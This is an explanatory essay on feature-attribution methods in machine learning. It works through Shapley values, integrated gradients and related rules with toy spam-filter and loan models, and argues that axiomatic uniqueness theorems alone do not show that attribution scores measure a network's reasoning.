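# Do axiomatic uniqueness theorems make attribution scores valid measurements of model reasoning?

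## Attribution scores and the argument from uniqueness

An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to an input or internal component of a machine-learning model to represent its contribution to a particular output. The inputs, usually called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan led an image classifier to its diagnosis, and an engineer may want to know whether an animal classifier responds to the animal or to the grass behind it.

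Two attribution methods come up repeatedly, Shapley values and integrated gradients. Shapley values adapt a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. Supporters of each can cite a uniqueness theorem, a proof that exactly one method in a stated class satisfies a stated list of conditions, called axioms. Such a proof is about methods, and whether it also gives a reason to believe that the scores measure something about a network depends on further assumptions.

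### A spam filter with three words

Take a filter that looks for the words "free", "prize" and "hello" in a message. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stand for the three words in that order, each equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. The output is the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam:

$$F(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 0.1 + 0.2\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_1x_2$$

A message with all three words gets 0.9 and a message with none gets 0.1, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to divide among the words. "Hello" gets no share, since the output never depends on it. The last term is harder to divide, because the 0.6 appears only when "free" and "prize" occur together, and nothing in the formula determines how much of it belongs to each word.

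The Shapley value deals with this by adding the words one at a time and averaging over every order of adding them. If "free" comes before "prize", "free" adds 0.2 to the output and "prize" adds 0.6. If "prize" comes first, it adds nothing and "free" adds 0.8. The averages are 0.5 for "free", 0.3 for "prize" and 0 for "hello". Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the empty message to the full one, happens to give the same three numbers for this model.

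A cruder method deletes one word at a time from the full message and records how much the output drops. Deleting "free" lowers the output by 0.8, and deleting "prize" lowers it by 0.6. Both figures are accurate facts about the filter, but they add up to 1.4, which is more than the whole difference.

All of these numbers compare the message with a reference input, called the baseline, which here is a message containing none of the words. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what happens when the cause is absent. For image networks they suggest a black image. For text they suggest setting the lists of numbers that represent the words to zero, though they concede that this is not a valid input to a text network. Other common baselines are the average input, a blurred image, or a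 distribution of inputs drawn from the training data. Shapley methods also need a value function, which is a rule that gives an output for every subset of features treated as present. For the filter, the rule is to set the missing words to 0.

The choice of baseline can change the scores considerably. Suppose the baseline is a message that already contains "free". The filter gives that message 0.3, so the difference to explain shrinks to 0.6, and all of it now goes to "prize". "Free" scores 0, although neither the filter nor the message has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the same effect in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using a model that multiplies two inputs. They conclude that both sets of scores are valid relative to their baselines and are answers to different questions.

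### The five axioms

Let $\phi_i(F)$ be the score of feature $i$ in model $F$, given an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$. The uniqueness theorems rely mainly on five conditions. Several have more than one name because game theorists and machine-learning researchers developed them separately.

- *Completeness* (also efficiency, or local accuracy): the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, $\sum_i \phi_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$. For the filter, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. The deletion scores fail here.
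- *Dummy* (also null player, or Sensitivity(b)): if $F$ does not depend on feature $i$, then $\phi_i(F) = 0$. This is why "hello" gets nothing.
- *Linearity* (also additivity): the scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores, $\phi_i(aF + bG) = a\,\phi_i(F) + b\,\phi_i(G)$. Apart from its constant, the filter is the sum of two smaller models, $0.2x_1$ and $0.6x_1x_2$. "Free" scores 0.2 in the first and 0.3 in the second, hence 0.5 in the whole.
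- *Symmetry* (also symmetry-preserving): if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then $\phi_i(F) = \phi_j(F)$. In the small model $0.6x_1x_2$ the two words play the same role, so each gets 0.3.
- *Implementation invariance*: if $F(z) = G(z)$ for every input $z$, then $\phi_i(F) = \phi_i(G)$ for every feature, however differently the two networks are built.

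Two networks illustrate the last condition. Let ReLU be the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. One network computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ and another computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$. The first subtracts 1 after an inner ReLU and the second subtracts it before, but they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair to show that two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can give different scores to networks with identical behaviour. They consider this a defect because training may produce either version by accident. Shapley's setting doesn't need a separate statement of the condition, because his rule is applied to the value function and doesn't refer to a network.

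### Why the 2017 paper turned to axioms

Before 2017, researchers mostly defended attribution methods by testing them. One test scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's output falls. A large fall is supposed to show that those pixels matter. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that scrambled images look unnatural, so the output may fall merely because the training data contained nothing like them. Another test measures how much of the score lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network may legitimately use the surroundings. In one of their examples, an image of a cabbage butterfly, part of the score falls on the leaf.

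They reported that none of the tests they could think of could distinguish between three possible sources of a strange result: the disturbance to the data, a fault in the model and a fault in the attribution method. The same paper later gives an example from a network that predicts the activity of molecules, in which several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The fault was in the network, though a reader could easily have blamed the attribution method. The network's architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. The researchers had to examine the architecture to establish this, since no axiom could have settled the question.

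Axioms can expose a fault in a method without any data. Take the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. A method that scores features by the slope at the input violates completeness here because it gives $x$ a score of zero, although only $x$ could have changed the output.

Researchers adopted the axioms in place of evidence that nobody knew how to collect, and they made fairly modest claims for them. In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues say that the axiomatic approach removes artefacts of the method, but that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network employs. A method can therefore satisfy every axiom without explaining the network's logic.

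### The theorem in recent use

Later users have often expected more of the Shapley value. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may answer "yellow" out of linguistic habit when shown a banana that is not yellow. The paper treats pieces of the question and patches of the image as features, scores them with Shapley values, and combines the scores into an index of how far the model relies on language alone. It justifies using Shapley values by calling them the unique attribution that satisfies four axioms (completeness, symmetry, linearity and dummy), and it describes the result as a "principled decomposition" of the prediction.

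The theorem covers only part of that index. It has no bearing on the quantity the researchers chose to divide up, which is how far the features pull the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone. It also has no bearing on their method of making a feature absent, which is to mask it from the network's attention, or on the formula that merges the text scores with the image scores. When Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested the index across nine models, accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest values to 15% in the tenth with the highest. This result is a good reason to use the index for predicting errors, and it does not depend on a uniqueness theorem.

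Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, go more directly from axioms to meaning. They apply Shapley values to FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT rates a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter at about 0.94 and a neutral baseline sentence at about −0.04. "Strong" scores 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, and these add up to the difference of 0.98, as completeness requires. Chen and Guo write that completeness makes the attributions "meaningful". But three equal shares would also add up to 0.98, so completeness doesn't establish that 0.95 is the right score for "strong". *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026), a space physics paper, likewise prefers integrated gradients to plain gradients for their "axiomatic guarantees".

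### Three things a score might measure

Words like "reliance" and "contribution" leave open what the scores are supposed to measure. An addition problem makes the possible meanings easy to distinguish. Suppose a language model has to add 36 and 59. We treat its answer as a number and use 0 + 0 as the baseline.

A score might measure how the output depends on the inputs. In this example, 36 of the 95 comes from the first number and 59 from the second. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give exactly this split, and they would give it for any device that adds correctly.

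It might instead measure the computation by which the network gets from input to output, which is what "model reasoning" means from here on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Part of the work resembled a lookup table, with internal features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and part was calculation. The scores 36 and 59 show none of these steps. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, classifies Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients as methods that identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links inputs to outputs. The survey also notes that researchers can apply the same methods to components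 inside a network, which brings them closer to the computation.

Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning as text. When asked how it got its answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Its explanation didn't mention anything like a lookup table and was a poor guide to its computation.

Written reasoning can be scored too. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) scored each step of a model's written solutions by how much it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. They estimated that chance by letting the model continue many times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model went back twice to look for its own mistake, in steps that read almost alike. The first left the chance unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. These scores describe how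 the answer depends on the text, which here serves as the input, but they do not show what the network computed while producing or reading it.

### The argument

People who cite a uniqueness theorem on behalf of a method seldom spell out how they get from the theorem to the scores. Something like the following seems to be needed:

1. Any correct measure of a feature's contribution satisfies the axioms.
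2. Exactly one method satisfies the axioms.
3. There is a definite quantity, the feature's contribution, to be measured.
4. So the scores of that one method measure it.

Premise (2) is a mathematical claim whose proof depends only on the axioms and the class of methods, so no experiment on a network could count against it. Premises (1) and (3) are claims about contribution, and proving (2) does not support them.

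The deletion scores satisfy dummy, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance, and fail only completeness. Yet someone who wants to know what would happen to the full message if its sender removed the word "free" needs the deletion score, 0.8, not the Shapley value, 0.5. Premise (1) can therefore hold only for a notion of contribution on which the parts have to add up to the whole, and a defender of the argument needs to give a reason to think that this notion is the one that matters. That reason may also depend on which of the three things the scores are meant to measure. Implementation invariance looks natural if they are meant to measure how the output depends on the input, but much less natural if they are meant to measure the computation, because it requires networks that compute the same function in different ways to receive the same scores.

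Premise (3) is easier to overlook. It assumes that "prize" has a share of the 0.6 before anyone chooses a method, just as a table has a length before anyone measures it. The filter's formula is fully known, yet inspecting it further would not reveal whether that share is 0.3 or some other figure. The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom. If no such share exists independently of the method, premise (1) is only vacuously true, and (4) does not follow.

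One can make (3) true by definition. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language models that work on a task together. It defines a model's "compositional strength" as its Shapley value in the team, so the Shapley value necessarily measures compositional strength. But the paper introduces the term as a name for how much the system gains from a model's presence, and that description fits the drop in performance when the model leaves at least as well as it fits an average over all possible teams. In practice, the paper uses this drop to estimate the Shapley value because it takes less computation.

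## The Shapley uniqueness theorem

For Shapley values, premise (2) rests on a theorem that Shapley published in 1953 about cooperative games. In such a game, players can form teams, and every possible team would earn a certain amount. The problem is to divide the full team's earnings among its members.

A game consists of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of $N$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. To turn a model into a game, a researcher treats the features as players and chooses a value function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the model's output with only the features in $S$ present, minus the baseline output.

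Suppose a bank's model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a steady income and also has savings or a guarantor. Otherwise it refuses (output 0). With $x_1$ for income, $x_2$ for savings and $x_3$ for the guarantor, the model is

$$F = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$$

The applicant has all three, and the baseline is an applicant with none. So $v$ equals 1 for the subsets $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, and 0 for the other five.

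### The theorem and its formula

A rule is any function $\phi$ that takes a game $v$ and returns a score $\phi_i(v)$ for each player. Four of the five axioms carry over when we replace the model with a game. Completeness becomes $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$. Symmetry applies to interchangeable features $i$ and $j$, meaning that $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither. Dummy applies to a feature $i$ with $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$. The theorem needs linearity only for plain sums, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$, which we will call additivity.

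The theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies all four, namely

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, because those features can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The formula therefore averages the change over every order of adding the features, as in the spam filter example.

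The loan model's three inputs can be added in six orders. Adding income turns a refusal into an approval in the four orders where savings or the guarantor comes before it. Adding savings does so only in the order income, savings, guarantor, and adding the guarantor does so only in the order income, guarantor, savings. The scores are therefore 2/3 for income, 1/6 for savings and 1/6 for the guarantor.

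The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms for Shapley's own version, the first of which covers both completeness and dummy. If the players in a set $T$ determine the value of every team by themselves, this axiom requires their scores to add up to $v(T)$. Taking $T = N$ gives completeness. If player $i$ is a dummy, then $N$ without $i$ is also such a set and has the same value as $N$, so $i$ must score zero.

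### The proof

The formula satisfies the axioms. Along any one order, the output goes from $v(\emptyset) = 0$ to $v(N)$, so the features' changes add up to $v(N)$, and so do their averages over all orders. A dummy feature never changes the output, so its score is zero. If two features are interchangeable, each makes the same change in one order that the other makes when their places are swapped. The average gives every order equal weight, so their scores are equal. Each score is a weighted sum of values of $v$, so a feature's score for $v + w$ is the sum of its scores for $v$ and $w$.

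It remains to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. The usual proof breaks every game into simple ones called unanimity games. *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) sets out this proof for students. For a non-empty set $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ has value 1 for any subset that contains all of $T$ and 0 for any other. When the players are features, $u_T$ is an AND over the members of $T$.

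1. Take any multiple $c\,u_T$. Features outside $T$ never change the output, so they score 0 by dummy. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they score the same by symmetry. The scores add up to $c$ by completeness, so each feature in $T$ gets $c/|T|$.
2. Every game is a sum of such multiples, $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$, in exactly one way. One finds the coefficients by starting with the smallest sets: $c_T$ is $v(T)$ minus the coefficients of all smaller non-empty sets inside $T$.
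3. By additivity, the scores of $v$ are the sums of the scores of its pieces, so $\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} c_T/|T|$.
4. The right-hand side depends only on $v$. Any two rules that satisfy the axioms therefore agree on every game, and since the Shapley formula is one such rule, there is no other.

In the loan model, no single feature achieves anything alone, so the coefficients for single features are 0. The pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ have coefficient 1 and the pair $\{2,3\}$ has 0. For the full set the coefficient is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, which corrects for counting the applicant with both savings and a guarantor twice. So

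$$v = u_{12} + u_{13} - u_{123}$$

and the scores are

$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right) + \left(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12\right) - \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16\right)$$

### Why the proof needs other games

For the loan model alone, completeness requires the scores to total 1, and symmetry requires savings and the guarantor to score the same. Dummy adds no constraint, since every feature affects the output in some case. So any scores of the form $(1 - 2t,\ t,\ t)$ satisfy these three axioms, including equal thirds and $(1, 0, 0)$. Additivity excludes all of these except the Shapley scores by tying the scores for this model to those for $u_{12}$, $u_{13}$ and $u_{123}$, functions that the bank never built.

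*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that, for a given game, the axioms need to hold only on its subgames and the games obtained by adding and subtracting them. In a subgame, some features are always absent. If the guarantor is always absent, the loan model becomes $u_{12}$, and if savings are always absent, it becomes $u_{13}$. The remaining piece, $u_{123}$, is $u_{12} + u_{13} - v$. The axioms therefore need to hold only for partly masked versions of the model and their sums and differences, which is a much weaker requirement than holding for every conceivable model but still extends beyond the model in question.

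The theorem fails if the class of games is too small. Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which two separate teams never lose by joining. Models often break that condition because adding a feature can lower an output, so attribution needs a proof that covers all games. Dubey gave one in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975). He also showed that the axioms allow more than one rule for simple monotonic games, where every value is 0 or 1 and adding a player never lowers it.

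The loan model belongs to that class. If two games in the class both reach 1, they both equal 1 when all features are present, so their sum equals 2 and falls outside the class. Additivity then applies to almost nothing within the class. Dividing $v(N)$ equally among the features that are not dummies satisfies all four axioms within the class, and it gives each non-dummy feature in the loan model one third.

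Dubey restored uniqueness by replacing one axiom with what is now usually called the transfer axiom. It requires the scores of "$v$ or $w$" plus the scores of "$v$ and $w$" to equal the scores of $v$ plus the scores of $w$. The loan model is "$u_{12}$ or $u_{13}$", and "$u_{12}$ and $u_{13}$" is $u_{123}$, so with this axiom the scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

### The same value from a different list

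The game theorist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity or dummy. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper whose result appeared in a journal in 1985, keeps completeness and symmetry and adds strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if player $i$ adds at least as much to every subset it joins in game $v$ as in game $w$, then $\phi_i(v) \geq \phi_i(w)$. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions.

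Applying strong monotonicity in both directions shows that a feature which makes the same changes in two games must get the same score in both. That is enough to work out the loan model:

1. In $-u_{123}$ all three features are interchangeable and the total is $-1$, so each scores $-1/3$.
2. Let $w = u_{12} - u_{123}$. The guarantor makes the same changes in $w$ as in $-u_{123}$, because $u_{12}$ does not involve it. So it scores $-1/3$ in $w$.
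3. The total for $w$ is 0, which leaves 1/3 for income and savings together. They are interchangeable in $w$, so each scores 1/6.
4. Savings makes the same changes in the loan model as in $w$, because the missing piece, $u_{13}$, does not involve savings. So savings scores 1/6 in the loan model.
5. By the same reasoning the guarantor also scores 1/6, and completeness leaves 2/3 for income.

None of these steps added the scores of two games. Young's general proof also uses unanimity games, by induction on the number of pieces, and additivity follows from it. A critic who finds additivity arbitrary would therefore also have to reject strong monotonicity, completeness or symmetry to reject the Shapley value.

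### Different values from different lists

Other lists of axioms lead to other rules. The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used in 1965 to study weighted voting, also averages the changes a feature makes. But it gives equal weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, to every subset of the other features, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order. Income can be added to four subsets of the other two features and changes the decision in three of them, so it scores 3/4. Savings and the guarantor each change the decision only when added to income alone, so each scores 1/4. The scores add up to 5/4, which violates completeness.

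The Banzhaf value also has a uniqueness theorem. It keeps symmetry and additivity, strengthens dummy so that a feature that always adds the same amount scores that amount, and replaces completeness with a merging condition. Under this condition, if two features are fused into a single unit that is either wholly present or wholly absent, the unit's score must be the sum of their separate scores. Fusing the two features in $u_{12}$ gives a unit that always adds 1, so the unit scores 1 and, by symmetry, each feature scores 1/2. Fusing two of the features in $u_{123}$ leaves an AND of two units, which score 1/2 each, so each of the fused features scores 1/4. Repeating this argument fixes the scores for every unanimity game, and additivity extends them to all other games. Income therefore scores $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/4 = 3/4$.

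The Shapley value fails the merging condition. If the bank records savings and a guarantor as a single item called "security", the model becomes an AND of income and security, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. When savings and the guarantor were recorded separately, their values totaled only 1/3. Given the other axioms, no rule can both keep scores the same when pixels are regrouped into patches and make scores add up to the output. Wanting the first property is a reason to prefer the Banzhaf value, and wanting the second is a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

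A more recent alternative even satisfies completeness. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule designed to need little computation, since an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of features. For each feature, the rule averages the change in output when the feature is added to the empty set and the change when it is added last. It then divides the rest of the total equally among the features for which at least one of these changes is not zero.

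Adding income alone doesn't change the loan model's output, but removing it from the full set lowers the output by 1, so income starts with 1/2. Adding savings or the guarantor alone has no effect, and neither does removing one of them from the full set, because the other remains, so both start with 0. The remaining 1/2 therefore goes to income, and the final scores are 1 for income and 0 for each of the others.

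Hiraki and colleagues prove that for four or more features ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- completeness;
- dummy;
- a restricted condition on how the difference between two features' scores may vary from game to game;
- equal splitting of interactions between pairs, in games with no interactions among three or more features;
- "information parsimony", which allows at most $2n + 2$ subsets to affect the scores.

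The Shapley value satisfies the first four axioms and fails only the last. With three features, $2n + 2$ equals $2^n$, so the last axiom excludes nothing and both rules satisfy it. But the theorem applies if we add a fourth feature that the bank ignores, such as the applicant's favourite colour. It then selects the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0, while the Shapley theorem selects 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

A score of zero for savings is strange if the score is supposed to show whether the model ever uses savings. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can give zero to features that are not dummies, and they defend this on computational grounds. In their tests on Californian house prices, with neural networks and tree-based models, the scores stayed close to exact Shapley values. Their rule agrees with the Shapley value whenever a game has no interactions among three or more features, but the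 loan model has a three-feature interaction, the term $-u_{123}$.

The table compares these rules on the loan model. It also includes three simple rules that show what happens without one of Shapley's four axioms.

| Rule | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Axiom of Shapley's that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | completeness |
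| ESENSC | 1 | 0 | 0 | additivity |
| Equal shares for all features that are not dummies | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | additivity |
| Equal shares for all features | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | dummy |
| Change on arrival in the fixed order income, savings, guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 | symmetry |

A rule may fail an axiom only on other games, so the failure isn't always visible from the numbers in a row. Three of these rules have uniqueness theorems but give three different answers for the same model, so uniqueness alone is not a reason to prefer one of them. The reason has to come from the axioms, and whether to accept them is a separate question.

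### How the theorem reached machine learning

Researchers had already applied Shapley's formula to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". What they added was a theorem about a whole class of methods. A method belongs to the class if it explains a prediction with a simple linear model,

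$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They placed six existing methods in this class, among them DeepLIFT and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one input.

They then imposed three conditions. Local accuracy is completeness. Missingness requires a feature already absent from the input to score zero. Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to two models instead of two games. According to their Theorem 1, only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. They concluded that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

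Young's theorem also requires symmetry. Lundberg and Lee left it out as "redundant" in their setting, arguing in the supplement that consistency implies it. The argument is wrong. Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* traces the error to a line that holds only if feature names cannot affect the explanation, which is an even stronger assumption than symmetry.

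The fixed-order rule in the last row of the table is a counterexample. Its scores add up to the total. It is also consistent, because each score is one of the feature's changes, which cannot shrink if a new model makes all of that feature's changes at least as large. Fisher proved that any weighted average over orders also has both properties. In the loan model, savings gets the weight of one order, the guarantor gets the weight of another, and income gets the weight of the remaining four, so the weights can be chosen to give any three non-negative scores that add up to 1.

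Unequal weights can be a reasonable choice. In one of Fisher's hypothetical examples, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive swab. The fever raises the estimate by 0.10 if the analyst learns of it before the swab result, and by 0.03 or 0.05 if afterwards. With equal weights, the fever scores about 0.07. If the swab result always comes last, which is roughly true in practice, the fever scores 0.10. Both sets of weights satisfy the three printed conditions, and only symmetry rules out the unequal weights.

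Van Batenburg's (2025) University of Amsterdam thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, checks the theorem line by line and confirms that symmetry does not follow. It also shows that the printed formula has the wrong weights. In one example, the two features present should share a total of 2, but the printed formula gives them 1/2 each. Lundberg and Lee list a slip in this formula in their errata, and it does not affect the method.

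Restoring symmetry causes a new problem if it also covers absent features. Suppose two features are interchangeable but the input contains only the first. Missingness gives the second a score of 0, and symmetry then gives the first 0 too, even if the first accounts for the entire change in the output. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. Only the Shapley value satisfies these restricted conditions together with local accuracy and missingness. The proof treats the present features as players, defines $v(S)$ as the output for $S$ minus the output for the empty set, and applies Young's theorem.

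The repair doesn't change any SHAP scores, but users now have to defend an explicit symmetry assumption to justify giving every feature ordering equal weight. Previously, equal weighting appeared to follow from consistency.

### What the theorem ranges over

The repaired theorem, like Shapley's original, applies to rules for dividing the payoff of a game that someone has already specified. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this limit when they say their result holds "for a given simplified input mapping", the procedure that turns a list of present features back into an input for the model. They then choose to use the model's expected output given the present features, but that choice is not part of the theorem.

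As with the spam filter, a different baseline would change the scores. If the applicant in the bank's baseline already had savings, the game would be $u_1$ and the Shapley scores would be 1, 0 and 0. The theorem would support these scores just as much as 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the axioms don't determine which of the two games represents the model.

The game also leaves out how the model works. A program that checks for income once and a program that checks for it twice, once with savings and once with a guarantor, produce the same eight values of $v$, and those values are a rule's only input.

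## The uniqueness claim for integrated gradients

The Shapley value depends only on what a model does when each feature is wholly present or wholly absent. Integrated gradients also depends on what the model does in between. The method moves all the features together, at a steady rate, from their baseline values $x'_i$ to their actual values $x_i$, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way:

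$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$. The integral averages this slope over the straight line from baseline to input, and the factor in front turns the average slope into a change in output. In the spam filter, the slope for "free" is $0.2 + 0.6x_2$, which equals $0.2 + 0.6t$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The average is 0.5, and because "free" goes from 0 to 1, its score is also 0.5. In practice a computer approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough.

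"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy the axioms. Both steps of that argument were wrong as stated. Later researchers proved corrected versions that need additional axioms.

### A rule for sharing costs

The formula comes from economics. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) describes how Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this theory into a way of setting prices, which they applied in 1978 to internal telephone bills. Suppose several departments share a telephone system. Let $x_i$ be department $i$'s demand and $F(x)$ the cost of meeting all the demands. Each department pays its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand as all demands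 grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. If we replace departments with features, cost with output and zero demand with the baseline, the charge becomes the integrated gradients score.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, explain how this rule relates to averaging over orders. In the Shapley value, each feature goes from its baseline value to its actual value in a single jump. If each feature instead moves in many small steps, with the steps of different features randomly ordered, most of the resulting routes stay close to the straight line. For reasonably well-behaved functions, the average over routes therefore approaches the integrated gradients score.

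They also proved that the two methods agree for every baseline and input only if $F$ is a sum of two kinds of terms: functions of a single variable, and products in which no variable is raised to a power above one. The spam filter has this form, so both methods gave the same scores. Replacing $0.6x_1x_2$ with $0.6x_1^2x_2$ would not change the filter's output for any real message, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. The Shapley scores would stay at 0.5 and 0.3, but integrated gradients would give 0.6 to "free" and 0.2 to "prize". The difference comes entirely from the filter's behaviour at fractional values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which do not correspond to any real message.

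### Path methods and completeness

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. A path method uses any reasonably smooth path $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and scores feature $i$ by

$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

where $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which feature $i$ is moving. The path is monotone if no feature ever turns back.

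*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates how the path affects the scores with $F = x_1x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). For a monotone path in the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature 1/2. A path that bulges above the diagonal gives more to $x_1$, but the two scores always add up to 1.

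The same holds for any smooth $F$ and any path. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\gamma_i'(t)$, so

$$\sum_i A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof of completeness doesn't require the path to be straight, so completeness gives no reason to prefer integrated gradients to another path method. Dummy, linearity and implementation invariance also hold for every path, because the scores depend only on the slopes of $F$.

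ReLU networks have kinks where the slope jumps, and the 2017 proof assumed only that the network is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this assumption is too weak, because a curve called Cantor's staircase meets it and still climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness under two stronger conditions. The output must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, and the function must have a slope at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks can fail the second condition. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the whole path from baseline to input runs along a kink, so the integrated gradients scores do not exist.

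### The argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance.
2. Among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

For step (1) they cited a theorem from the cost-sharing literature, and for step (2) they gave a proof of their own.

"Path methods" in step (1) must include averages over several paths, because an average of methods that satisfy the four axioms also satisfies them. The Shapley value is such an average, taken over $n!$ paths along the edges of a box, one for each order of adding the features. It also preserves symmetry, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. So even if both steps had been correct, they would have shown only that integrated gradients is the one symmetric method that uses a single path.

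For any path that leaves the diagonal, step (2) finds a symmetric function whose two features get different scores. Suppose two features start equal and finish equal, but the first is larger than the second on some stretch of a monotone path. Let $a$ be their common value when they separate and $b$ their common value when they meet again. Let $g(z)$ be 0 below $a$, rise at slope 1 from $a$ to $b$, and stay constant after that. The function $F = g(x_1)g(x_2)$ treats the two features alike and changes only on the stretch where they differ. There, the two scores are again the areas under and above the path, but within a smaller square. The path stays on one side of the diagonal, so the areas differ and symmetry fails.

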